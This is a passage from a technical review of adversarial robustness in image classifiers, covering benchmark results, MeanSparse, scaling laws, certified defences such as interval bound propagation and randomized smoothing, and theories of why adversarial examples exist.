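Robust accuracy has also improved on the small-photograph datasets. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, RobustBench lists 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network, 65.87% for a network from October 2020, and 73.71% for the leader, from Bartoldson and colleagues. For CIFAR-100, the top-ranked network has 42.67%.

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. Both results are higher than those of the leaders on the lists, but the lists do not include them.

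| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | RobustBench leader | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Liu and colleagues | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | AdvXL | 83.9% | 71.0% |

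The best defenses on ImageNet score nearly as well as those on CIFAR-10 and much better than those on CIFAR-100, but the comparison is not fair because the ImageNet attacker may change each pixel value by only half as much. AdvXL was also trained on over a billion real pictures, while the leading CIFAR models were trained mostly on generated ones. The number of classes affects the task too, since random guessing gets 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet.

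The two CIFAR datasets are easier to compare with each other because they have the same picture size and perturbation budget. The leading models' robust accuracy still differs by 31 points between them. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many real training pictures per class, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from harder distinctions and how much from fewer examples.

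Extra data helps even on these small datasets. When Wu and colleagues trained a transformer only on CIFAR-10's own images, it had 77.16% accuracy on clean images and 56.85% under a 40-step PGD attack. When nine tenths of the training images came from a generator, those figures rose to 94.40% and 73.77%.

### MeanSparse

The network in second place on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list has the highest AutoAttack score. It uses MeanSparse, an operation that researchers add to a network after adversarial training. MeanSparse replaces values inside the network that are close to their average with the average itself. This removes small variations, including many that an attacker has introduced, and the designers found that it hardly reduces clean accuracy.

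The operation also creates flat regions that mask the gradient, so RobustBench's maintainers list a second figure, from PGD-style attacks that replace the operation with a differentiable substitute.

| Dataset and original network | Original network | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
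| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under the adaptive attack, the network with MeanSparse scores slightly below the original in all three cases. The apparent gain came from the weakness of the standard test. This affects the ImageNet ranking too, because the leading entry in Bunzel's analysis, at 62.12%, is a Swin-L with MeanSparse. Bunzel used AutoAttack scores, so that figure is provisional until someone runs the adaptive attack on that network.

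### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered photographs. Papers on defences seldom report how much less accurate, because they compare a new robust network with older robust ones. Bunzel collected the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks from RobustBench and compared each with conventionally trained networks.

For all 30 robust ImageNet networks, Bunzel found the published accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design, which allows the fairest comparison. The robust networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on clean photographs. The worst was 20.5 points less accurate, and one was 0.4 points more accurate. For the CIFAR networks with an ordinary counterpart of exactly the same design, the average drop in accuracy was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, both at 8/255.

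These averages include old and weak networks, and the mean clean accuracy of new robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. The averages also depend on which ordinary network each robust one is compared with. Where there was a choice, Bunzel used the one trained with the original recipe. Improved recipes give ordinary networks higher accuracy, so using them would make the measured loss of accuracy larger. But the two networks in a pair often differ in other ways besides adversarial training, such as how long they were trained.

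Someone choosing a network for a product might care more about how a robust network compares with the best ordinary one than with an ordinary one of the same design. The best ordinary ImageNet network in Bunzel's comparison has 91.0% accuracy. The ten most robust networks on the list average 77.9%, about 13 points lower. AdvXL's 83.9% is 7.1 points lower, so scale has narrowed the gap but not closed it.

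MixedNUTS, a system listed on RobustBench, combines the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy is 83.08%, almost eight points above that of the list's leader, and its robust accuracy is 41.80%, less than one point below. Some of the loss in clean accuracy that comes with robustness is therefore due to using a single network for both clean and adversarial images. Whether any of the loss is unavoidable is a theoretical question that can't be settled with these measurements.

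### Does ordinary training on more data help?

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so it would be useful if ordinary training on enough pictures produced the same robustness. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of pictures that a model classified correctly at first but got wrong after they were altered.

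The success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data. But the models with more data also tended to be larger. When the researchers fitted both factors together, the result was

success rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 × log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 × log₁₀(parameters)

By this formula, a thousand times as much data lowers the success rate by only 1.4 points, while ten times as many parameters lowers it by 12.5. Data quality also seemed to matter. The model DINOv2, trained on 142 million carefully selected pictures, had the lowest success rate, 10.3%, even though other models were trained on far more.

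These results are weak evidence about robustness to the attacks used on AdvXL. The alterations were colour shifts, semi-transparent overlaid patterns, pasted-in objects, blur and similar damage, and artistic versions of the subject. They had no size limit, and nobody used gradients to search for the most harmful one. A model can handle such changes well and still misclassify every photograph after a small, carefully chosen perturbation.

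Direct tests suggest that a large dataset does not make a model robust without adversarial training. In *Double Visual Defense*, an ordinary CLIP model trained on 400 million pictures had 76.6% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 0% under attack at 4/255. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. Large datasets helped AdvXL because its designers perturbed the pictures during training.

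### Does robustness level off?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far scale can take adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained eight sizes of one type of network, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated pictures. They also varied the quality of the pictures, using a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network and the amount of data. For perfect pictures, it is

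L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Less realistic pictures raise E, so adding more of them can't make up for their poor quality.

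The formula implied that the previous record-holding network was too large for the amount of its training data, and that network and data should grow at about the same rate. Using the same computation as that record, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and robust accuracy rose by about one point to 71.59%. A larger run on 500 million samples produced their 73.71% result.

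The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated pictures and unlimited computation. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which the researchers equate to 3,000 years on 25,000 leading graphics processors. Their record run took a little over 10²¹ operations. In a small test the researchers ran, people also classified about 90% of the attacked pictures correctly, so part of the remaining error may come from the pictures themselves.

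The plateau depends on several assumptions. The formula includes a constant floor by design, so the data determine only its height. All the networks were of one type and were trained with one method, so a better method could have a lower floor. The researchers also had to convert predicted loss into accuracy and extrapolate across about nine orders of magnitude of computation. A second formula that treated picture quality differently gave a similar floor, which is some reassurance about the mathematics but not about the training method.

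Wu and colleagues' transformer is a first test of the assumption about network type. It beat the 73.71% record by 1.3 percentage points using 50 million generated pictures, compared with the 300 million Bartoldson and colleagues used. A different design can therefore do better with less data, but 75% is too far below 90% to test whether results plateau there.

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, saw no saturation in AdvXL's results on ImageNet, even when they trained twenty times as long. The two findings are compatible, because a curve that will flatten at 90% can still be rising steadily at 71%, and Wang and colleagues made no predictions beyond the range they tested. Their smaller perturbation budget could also mean a higher ceiling.

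In the AdvXL results, the gap between clean and robust accuracy closes slowly. Between the first and last rows of the scaling table, computation rose 77-fold and robust accuracy rose by 15.7 points, but clean accuracy rose too, so the gap narrowed only from 20.5 points to 15.1. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest repeating their analysis with transformers on ImageNet. Until someone does, there is no comparable estimate of where robust accuracy on full-size photographs would stop rising.

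## What robustness can be proved?

A proof that no perturbation within a given budget changes a classifier's answer rules out every future attack within that budget. The guarantee applies only to the norm and budget specified in the proof.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of an adversarial perturbation that an attack missed. A small MNIST network still classified a digit as an 8 after 200 steps of PGD from 10 random starts, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same budget that made the network classify it as a 2.

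Exhaustive searches work only on fairly small networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, put the limit then at about 100,000 internal values, far too few for ImageNet classifiers. Most certification therefore uses methods that need less computation and either prove an image safe or reach no conclusion. They sometimes reach no conclusion about images that have no adversarial example, so certified accuracy is a lower limit on robust accuracy.

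### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation replaces each pixel value with the range of values the attacker could give it, then calculates the range each later number in the network could take. If the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no perturbation within the budget can change the answer.

Most layers compute weighted sums, Wx + b. For these it is easiest to describe a range by its midpoint m and its half-width r:

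new midpoint = Wm + b

new half-width = |W|r

Here |W| is the table of weights with the minus signs removed. Between the weighted sums, many networks apply a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Since ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, the method applies it to both ends of the range.

Take a layer with two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, and a budget of 0.1. The layer computes one score for each of two classes, and A is the right class:

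A = 2x₁ − x₂

B = 2x₂ − x₁

The midpoint for A is 1.0 and the half-width is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, so A lies between 0.7 and 1.3. The midpoint for B is −0.2 with the same half-width, so B lies between −0.5 and 0.1, or between 0 and 0.1 after ReLU. A therefore exceeds B by at least 0.6 under any attack within the budget of 0.1. With a budget of 0.2, A could fall to 0.4 and B could rise to 0.4, so the proof would fail.

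The ranges are usually far too wide to prove anything about a network with ordinary training. Gowal and colleagues therefore put the bounds into the training loss. Half of the final loss is the usual loss, and the other half is the loss in the worst case, with the right class at the bottom of its range and all the others at the top. They also raised the budget slowly from zero, because training was unstable otherwise. Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as two extra passes through the network, so this training was faster than adversarial training with seven PGD steps.

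Gowal and colleagues ran a slow exact solver on their trained MNIST networks and certified 97.77% of test images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and 91.95% at 0.3. With interval bounds alone, they certified almost as many, 97.08% and 91.79%. Under a PGD attack at a budget of 0.1, the network's accuracy was 97.89%, so its true robust accuracy is between 97.77% and 97.89%. At 0.3, Melis and colleagues' 2026 network improves on the certified result by only about two points.

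The results were much worse on photographs. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 32.04% at 8/255. For ImageNet, the group shrank the pictures to 64×64 pixels and allowed a change of only one grey level. They certified 6.13% of the images, and clean accuracy was 15.96%. An adversarially trained network of the same design had 48.48% clean accuracy and 29.97% under PGD, but the group could prove nothing useful about its robustness.

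The bounds are loose because interval arithmetic does not account for how the numbers inside a network depend on each other. Suppose two of them are copies of one pixel, whose value lies between 0.5 and 0.7. Their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic puts it anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2. Such errors build up with depth. If the absolute weights feeding each number add up to 2, every range doubles at each layer and is 1,024 times as wide after ten layers. Training can keep the ranges narrow by restricting the weights, but this makes the network worse at telling classes apart. The restriction does much less harm to a network that must separate 10 digits than to one that must separate 1,000 kinds of object.

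### Certifying by majority vote

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by ignoring what happens inside the network. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, has the network classify each one, and takes the most common answer. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for every pixel value. If f is the original network, the smoothed classifier g is

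g(x) = the class c that maximises the probability that f(x + noise) = c

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as a guess at the winner.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, compute a number p that is below the label's true probability with 99.9% confidence.
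4. If p is above one half, certify the label within an ℓ2 radius of R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for a probability of 50%, about 1 for 84% and about 2 for 97.7%.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network labels 85,000 of the 100,000 copies "tabby cat". The lower bound p is then about 0.8465, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.02, and the radius is 0.5 × 1.02 = 0.51. No perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below 0.51 can change the smoothed classifier's answer. With 99,000 votes, the radius would be about 1.1. Even with all 100,000, it would be only 1.9, or about 3.8σ, because a finite sample can never show that the probability is exactly 1. Larger radii therefore need more noise, which makes the pictures harder to recognise.

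The proof looks for the worst possible network. Adding a perturbation δ to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all networks that give the right label with probability p before the move, the one that suffers most has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with the right label on one side and a wrong one on the other. After the move, this worst network still gives the right label with probability

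Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ turns standard deviations back into a probability. The result is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, a perturbation of length 0.4 could cut the cat's share of the vote from 85% to 59% at worst, which is still a majority. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from the vote probabilities alone.

The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it works for networks of any size. Gradient masking doesn't affect the certificate, which depends on counting votes rather than on gradients. The network only has to classify noisy pictures well, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy pictures.

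### ImageNet results since 2019

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. The first smoothing method to produce certificates on ImageNet, from 2018, had certified 16%. Later in 2019, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* raised the figure to 56% by attacking the smoothed classifier during training.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues made the next big gain without any new training in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). They passed each noisy copy through a published diffusion model to remove the noise, then gave the result to a published classifier. Certified accuracy was 71.1% at a radius of 0.5, and clean accuracy was 82.8%. The certificate holds against any attack within that radius because the denoiser and classifier together serve as the network f in the proof. DiffPure cleans images in a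 similar way but has no proof of robustness.

Carlini and colleagues ran the diffusion model only once per copy, at the setting that matched σ, instead of over many steps. The resulting picture was blurrier, but the classifier recognised it more often, because running many steps tends to add sharp details that were not in the original. At high noise levels, even one step can produce features of the wrong class. Carlini and colleagues suspect this is why their method certified only 13.1% of images at a radius of 3.0, while an earlier method reached 23.4%.

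Much of the improvement at small radii came from a stronger classifier. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, repeated the method with a smaller classifier and certified 61.0% at a radius of 0.5. Their own method trains a single network to produce similar representations of noisy and clean versions of a picture, so it needs no separate denoiser. It did slightly better at small radii and clearly better at large ones.

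Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues appear to have published the highest figures, in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025). They kept the diffusion denoiser but trained the classifier on images whose added noise had been adjusted to raise its loss. The table gives each method's certified accuracy on ImageNet. The second column converts the radius into the largest change, in grey levels out of 255, that an attacker could make to every pixel value at once while staying within that radius.

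| ℓ2 radius | Change to every value | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues | Lei and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 49% | 71.1% | 64.0% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 37% | 54.3% | 51.2% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.99 | 29% | 38.1% | 40.0% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 1.3 | 19% | 29.5% | 32.6% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 12% | 13.1% | not given | 29% |

Each column combines results from classifiers with different noise levels, so no single classifier achieves all the figures in a column. The samples are small: 500 images each for Cohen and Lei, 1,000 for Carlini, and 100 for Hedayatnia and colleagues. With 100 images, the margin of error is about nine points, so Hedayatnia and colleagues' 74% is not clearly better than 71.1%. Their lead at a radius of 1.5 is harder to attribute to chance.

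Diffusion denoisers still seem to give the best certified results in 2026. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) introduces a faster method that beats every earlier ImageNet result in its comparison except those that use diffusion models.

### How small the guarantee is

A radius of 0.5 sounds larger than it is. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet input, a perturbation of that length changes each one by

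0.5 / √150,528 = 0.0013

or about a third of one grey level. The attacker can also concentrate the change, for example by moving one value by 127 grey levels or 100 values by about 13 each.

The usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 length of up to

4/255 × √150,528 = 6.1

which is 12 times as long. Carlini and colleagues' certified 71.1% and AdvXL's robust accuracy of 71.0% therefore look alike but describe very different attackers. The first is a proof against changes of ℓ2 length 0.5. The second is accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, with no proof.

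Smoothing still proves far more about photographs than interval bounds do. Hedayatnia and colleagues used smoothing to certify 56% of their sample at a radius of 1.5, which covers any change of just under one grey level to every value. Gowal and colleagues used interval bounds on much smaller pictures and certified 6% at one grey level.

The same radius is a stronger guarantee on a smaller image, because the change is spread over fewer values. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 35.5% at 1.0, after adjusting the classifier to denoised images. CIFAR-10 has only 10 classes, yet both figures are below those for ImageNet. A radius of 1.0 allows about 4.6 grey levels per value on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.66 on ImageNet. Digits are easier to certify under the ℓ2 norm as well. The best smoothed classifiers that Hedayatnia and colleagues list certify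 93.0% of MNIST images at a radius of 1.0, which allows about nine grey levels per value.

### Why smoothing struggles with ℓ∞ budgets

Certifying an ImageNet picture at 4/255 through its ℓ2 radius would require a radius of 6.1. With 100,000 noisy copies, the radius can be at most 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 1.6 even if every copy got the right label. That standard deviation is greater than the whole range from black to white. With weaker noise, at σ = 1, clean accuracy was already down to 60% for Carlini and colleagues and 68% for Hedayatnia and colleagues.

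Normally distributed noise suits the ℓ2 norm, but Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that no other choice of noise avoids the difficulty with the ℓ∞ norm. Guaranteeing an ℓ∞ budget of ε for an image with d values requires noise whose standard deviation is at least proportional to ε√d in 99% of the values. Going from MNIST to ImageNet at the same ε raises that minimum about 14-fold. They conclude that for large enough images the noise will overwhelm the content. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reached a similar result for noise drawn independently for each value, and found that the normal distribution does essentially as well as any other as images grow.

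There are two reasons not to overinterpret these theorems. First, Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images also tolerate more noise, because noise in neighbouring pixels averages out. Enlarging a picture without adding detail increases the noise it can tolerate at the same rate as the noise required for the guarantee. Second, Blum and colleagues consider guarantees that must hold for every possible network f. A proof that used facts about one particular network could do better, as interval bounds do on MNIST. The theorems limit smoothing as a general-purpose method, but leave open whether some other method could prove robustness at 4/255.

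### The cost of a certificate, and the chance that it is wrong

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture on one graphics card. At that rate, certifying ImageNet's 50,000 standard test pictures would take 64 days, so the published figures rest on a few hundred pictures. Carlini and colleagues cut the number of noisy copies to 10,000, but each copy must pass through a large diffusion model as well as the classifier. Lei and colleagues measured 3 minutes 52 seconds per picture for their version of that method, and 52 minutes for the slowest diffusion method they tested. Their own best network took 1 minute 41 seconds with 100,000 copies. A smaller network with 10,000 copies took six seconds and certified 62.6% of pictures at a radius of 0.5.

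*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification almost tenfold by using fewer samples and calculating how noise would pass through a locally linear approximation of the network. Its certificates are proofs about the real network only if the approximation's error is also bounded, a condition that Cohen and colleagues' theorem does not require.

Making a prediction takes less computation than certifying one. With 100 noisy copies of each picture, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per picture and was right 65% of the time, but it abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can push the vote close to a tie without leaving the certified radius. The classifier may then abstain, but the guarantee rules out a wrong answer.

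Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, because the sample of noisy copies may be unrepresentative. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, argue that this makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing the risk would take many more copies. Their objection about the risk of error seems overstated. In the tabby cat example, lowering that risk to one in a million with the same 100,000 copies shrinks the radius only from 0.511 to 0.507. Their objection about computing time is much stronger.

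### Proofs without noise

Hu and colleagues instead propose building a network whose outputs cannot change quickly. A function has a Lipschitz constant of K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. If the right class leads the runner-up by 0.6, and the lead has a Lipschitz constant of 1.2, then no perturbation shorter than 0.6/1.2 = 0.5 can eliminate the lead. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on ten years of such networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that the certificate takes only a single pass through the network. It is also certain, with no sampling error.

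It is difficult to find a K small enough to be useful. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid K for the whole network, but it is usually far larger than necessary, much as interval bounds are wider than the true ranges. Hu and colleagues avoid this by using only operations that never lengthen a perturbation. Their layers rotate the list of internal values, move some of them to neighbouring positions in the picture, and take absolute values. This design let them train networks with up to two billion parameters, while most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million.

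Hu and colleagues' largest network certifies 41.2% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14, with 57.0% clean accuracy. Spread evenly across an image, a change of that size is less than a tenth of a grey level per value. A second version, trained for a radius of 1.0, certifies 22.4% at that radius, with 41.0% clean accuracy. The previous best network of this kind in their comparison certified 14.2% at a radius of 1.0, while smoothing reached 37% in 2019 and 64% in 2025. Doubling the network from one to two billion parameters added only 1.3 percentage points at the same radius. They have not yet trained it on a large collection of captioned web pictures, the source of much of AdvXL's improvement.

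## Why do adversarial examples exist at all?

Adversarial training and certification both work without a theory of where adversarial examples come from, and researchers still disagree about the several theories proposed. The answer matters for defence because a different network design might remove adversarial examples if they come from how today's networks work, but a new design alone won't if they come from the photographs.

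When Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples in deep networks, they offered only an analogy with the rational numbers to explain them. A number picked at random is almost certain to be irrational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Misclassified images might likewise be too rare to turn up in a test set but still lie close to every photograph. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that this doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange pattern of errors.

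### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear, rather than too intricate. Designers build networks mostly from weighted sums and functions such as ReLU, because nearly linear networks are easier to train. In such a network, thousands of tiny pixel changes can all push a score in the same direction, as in the earlier example of a linear classifier.

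Two of their experiments support this. When they moved an image of a 4 steadily in the direction of the gradient's sign, the network's ten scores changed almost linearly. The image stayed misclassified over a wide range of step sizes, which would not happen if errors lay in tiny isolated pockets. They also tested a linear classifier on adversarial examples made for a deep network. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, which suggests that the deep network had learned something close to a linear rule.

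Goodfellow and colleagues then tried a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs near a stored pattern. The attack still caused errors on 55.4% of digits, but the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the deep network. But this type of network handles ordinary variation in images poorly. They also could not train deeper versions that both resisted attack and fitted the training data.

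One weakness Tanay and Griffin found in the argument is that extra pixels don't necessarily help the attacker. To test this, they trained two linear classifiers to separate 3s from 7s, one on 28×28 images and one on the same digits enlarged to 200×200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of digits took perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

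They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is completely black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and give every pixel in the right half equal weight. The most direct way to change its answer is to lighten or darken the whole right half past mid-grey, which also changes what a person sees. The images are artificial, but they show that linearity alone doesn't make a classifier vulnerable.

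Linear classifiers and deep networks also fail in different ways. The perturbations that fool a linear digit classifier are easy to see and look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, while those that fool a deep network on ImageNet look like static and are too faint to notice. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) adds that linearity does not explain why PGD does more damage than a one-step attack. Linearity explains how small changes can have a large total effect, but not why training makes a network sensitive to these particular changes.

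### A boundary that leans towards the data

Tanay and Griffin's explanation starts from the fact that photographs fill only a thin slice of the space of possible images. The boundary between two classes can tilt in directions in which photographs hardly vary, because the training set has no images there that a tilted boundary would misclassify.

Suppose images vary a lot in one direction, which separates the classes, and hardly at all in a second direction. An image that is 1 unit from a boundary perpendicular to the first direction is only cos 81° = 0.16 units from a boundary tilted 81 degrees toward that direction. If the variance in the second direction is a millionth of that in the first, increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the predicted labels of only 0.2% of images. Test accuracy would hardly change, but an attacker could use a perturbation less than a sixth as long.

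In their experiments with linear classifiers, strong tilts came from overfitting, and a penalty on large weights prevented them. That is hard to reconcile with the transfer of adversarial examples between models, since networks that overfitted to different images should tilt in different directions. Their mathematics also covers only linear classifiers. Still, tilting may be part of what adversarial training corrects, as *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures.

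### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced the problem to the data. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Some of those patterns are so faint that a small perturbation can reverse them.

They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, its usefulness is

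average of y·f(x)

and its usefulness under attack is

average of [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y·f(x + δ) ]

A feature is useful but non-robust if the first number is clearly above zero and the second is not.

An example with two unscaled measurements shows why a network would rely on such a feature. Measurement A averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Measurement B averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05, so it separates the classes better. The attacker may change each measurement by 0.2.

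| Classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 84% | 79% |
| B only | 98% | 2% |
| Best combination for clean accuracy | 99% | 8% |

The best combination gives B forty times as much weight as A. Training for clean accuracy therefore produces a classifier that fails under attack, even without overfitting.

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network only on images that looked mislabelled:

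1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class and add a small perturbation that makes the network give that label.
3. Relabel the image as the target class, so that a picture of a dog might now carry the label "cat".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels alone.
5. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered test images with their correct labels.

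In one version, they chose the target class at random. In the other, they followed a fixed rule, such as always relabelling dogs as cats. They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet images into a few broad classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random wrong label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
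| Perturbed, wrong label by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-rule result is lower but more informative. If the new network had learned from the visible objects, it would call dogs cats and get nearly every test image wrong. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned patterns from the perturbations that also occur in unaltered photographs and predict their correct labels.

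In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed fragile features instead. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network represented the two almost identically in its last internal layer. A new network trained in the ordinary way on the adjusted images was accurate on the original test set and also fairly robust. When they used an ordinary network to make the adjusted images, the new network had almost no robustness. This is good evidence that the training data affect robustness, although the method needs an adversarially trained network.

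The same account explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If a fragile pattern predicts the label, independently trained networks are likely to learn it, and a perturbation that reverses it will fool all of those that do. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

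### The replies to the experiment

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Preetum Nakkiran's reply in a discussion of the paper published by the online journal *Distill*, described adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks and cannot be used to train a new network to classify ordinary images. These perturbations fool a network without using any pattern that predicts the label. Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability can have other sources, but answer that networks will stay vulnerable as long as useful fragile features exist and training does nothing to discourage their use. They also count Nakkiran's result as support for their explanation of why adversarial examples transfer, since the perturbations that were useless for training also did not transfer.

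Gabriel Goh found that when the wrong labels are random, a perturbation may add slight robust evidence for the new label, and a network can gain a small amount of test accuracy from this evidence alone. This objection applies much less to the fixed-rule version, because the robust evidence there points to the wrong class. Goh also pointed out that the formal definition of a "useful, non-robust" feature is too loose, since a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one can satisfy it. Ilyas and colleagues concede this, but say that networks trained on such mixtures would not have classified the test images correctly.

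A study of privacy gives further, weaker support. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, reversed adversarial training so that face recognisers would rely on fragile features. Attackers' success rate at reconstructing recognisable faces from one such network fell from 84% to 6.5%. The networks were also more accurate than those with earlier privacy defences. This fits the idea that a network can classify well using patterns that mean nothing to people. But Torp and colleagues used robust accuracy to measure reliance on fragile features, so their results are not independent evidence that those features cause vulnerability.

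Researchers also disagree about whether relying on such features is a mistake. Ilyas and colleagues say that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, likewise treats the fragile patterns as useful predictors that people don't perceive. Salvatore and colleagues reply that accepting this means giving up on making machine vision work like human vision.

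### Rare errors that lie close to everything

Another possible cause is the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where a classifier can be almost perfect and still have an error close to most of its inputs. Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied this in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) with a task that has an exact answer. Every input is a point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere it is on. According to the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, one network trained on a million points made no errors on 10 million test points, yet its boundary was in the wrong place along most of its axes.

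That network's boundary was an ellipsoid. It labels a point "inner" if

a₁x₁² + a₂x₂² + … + aₙxₙ² < 1

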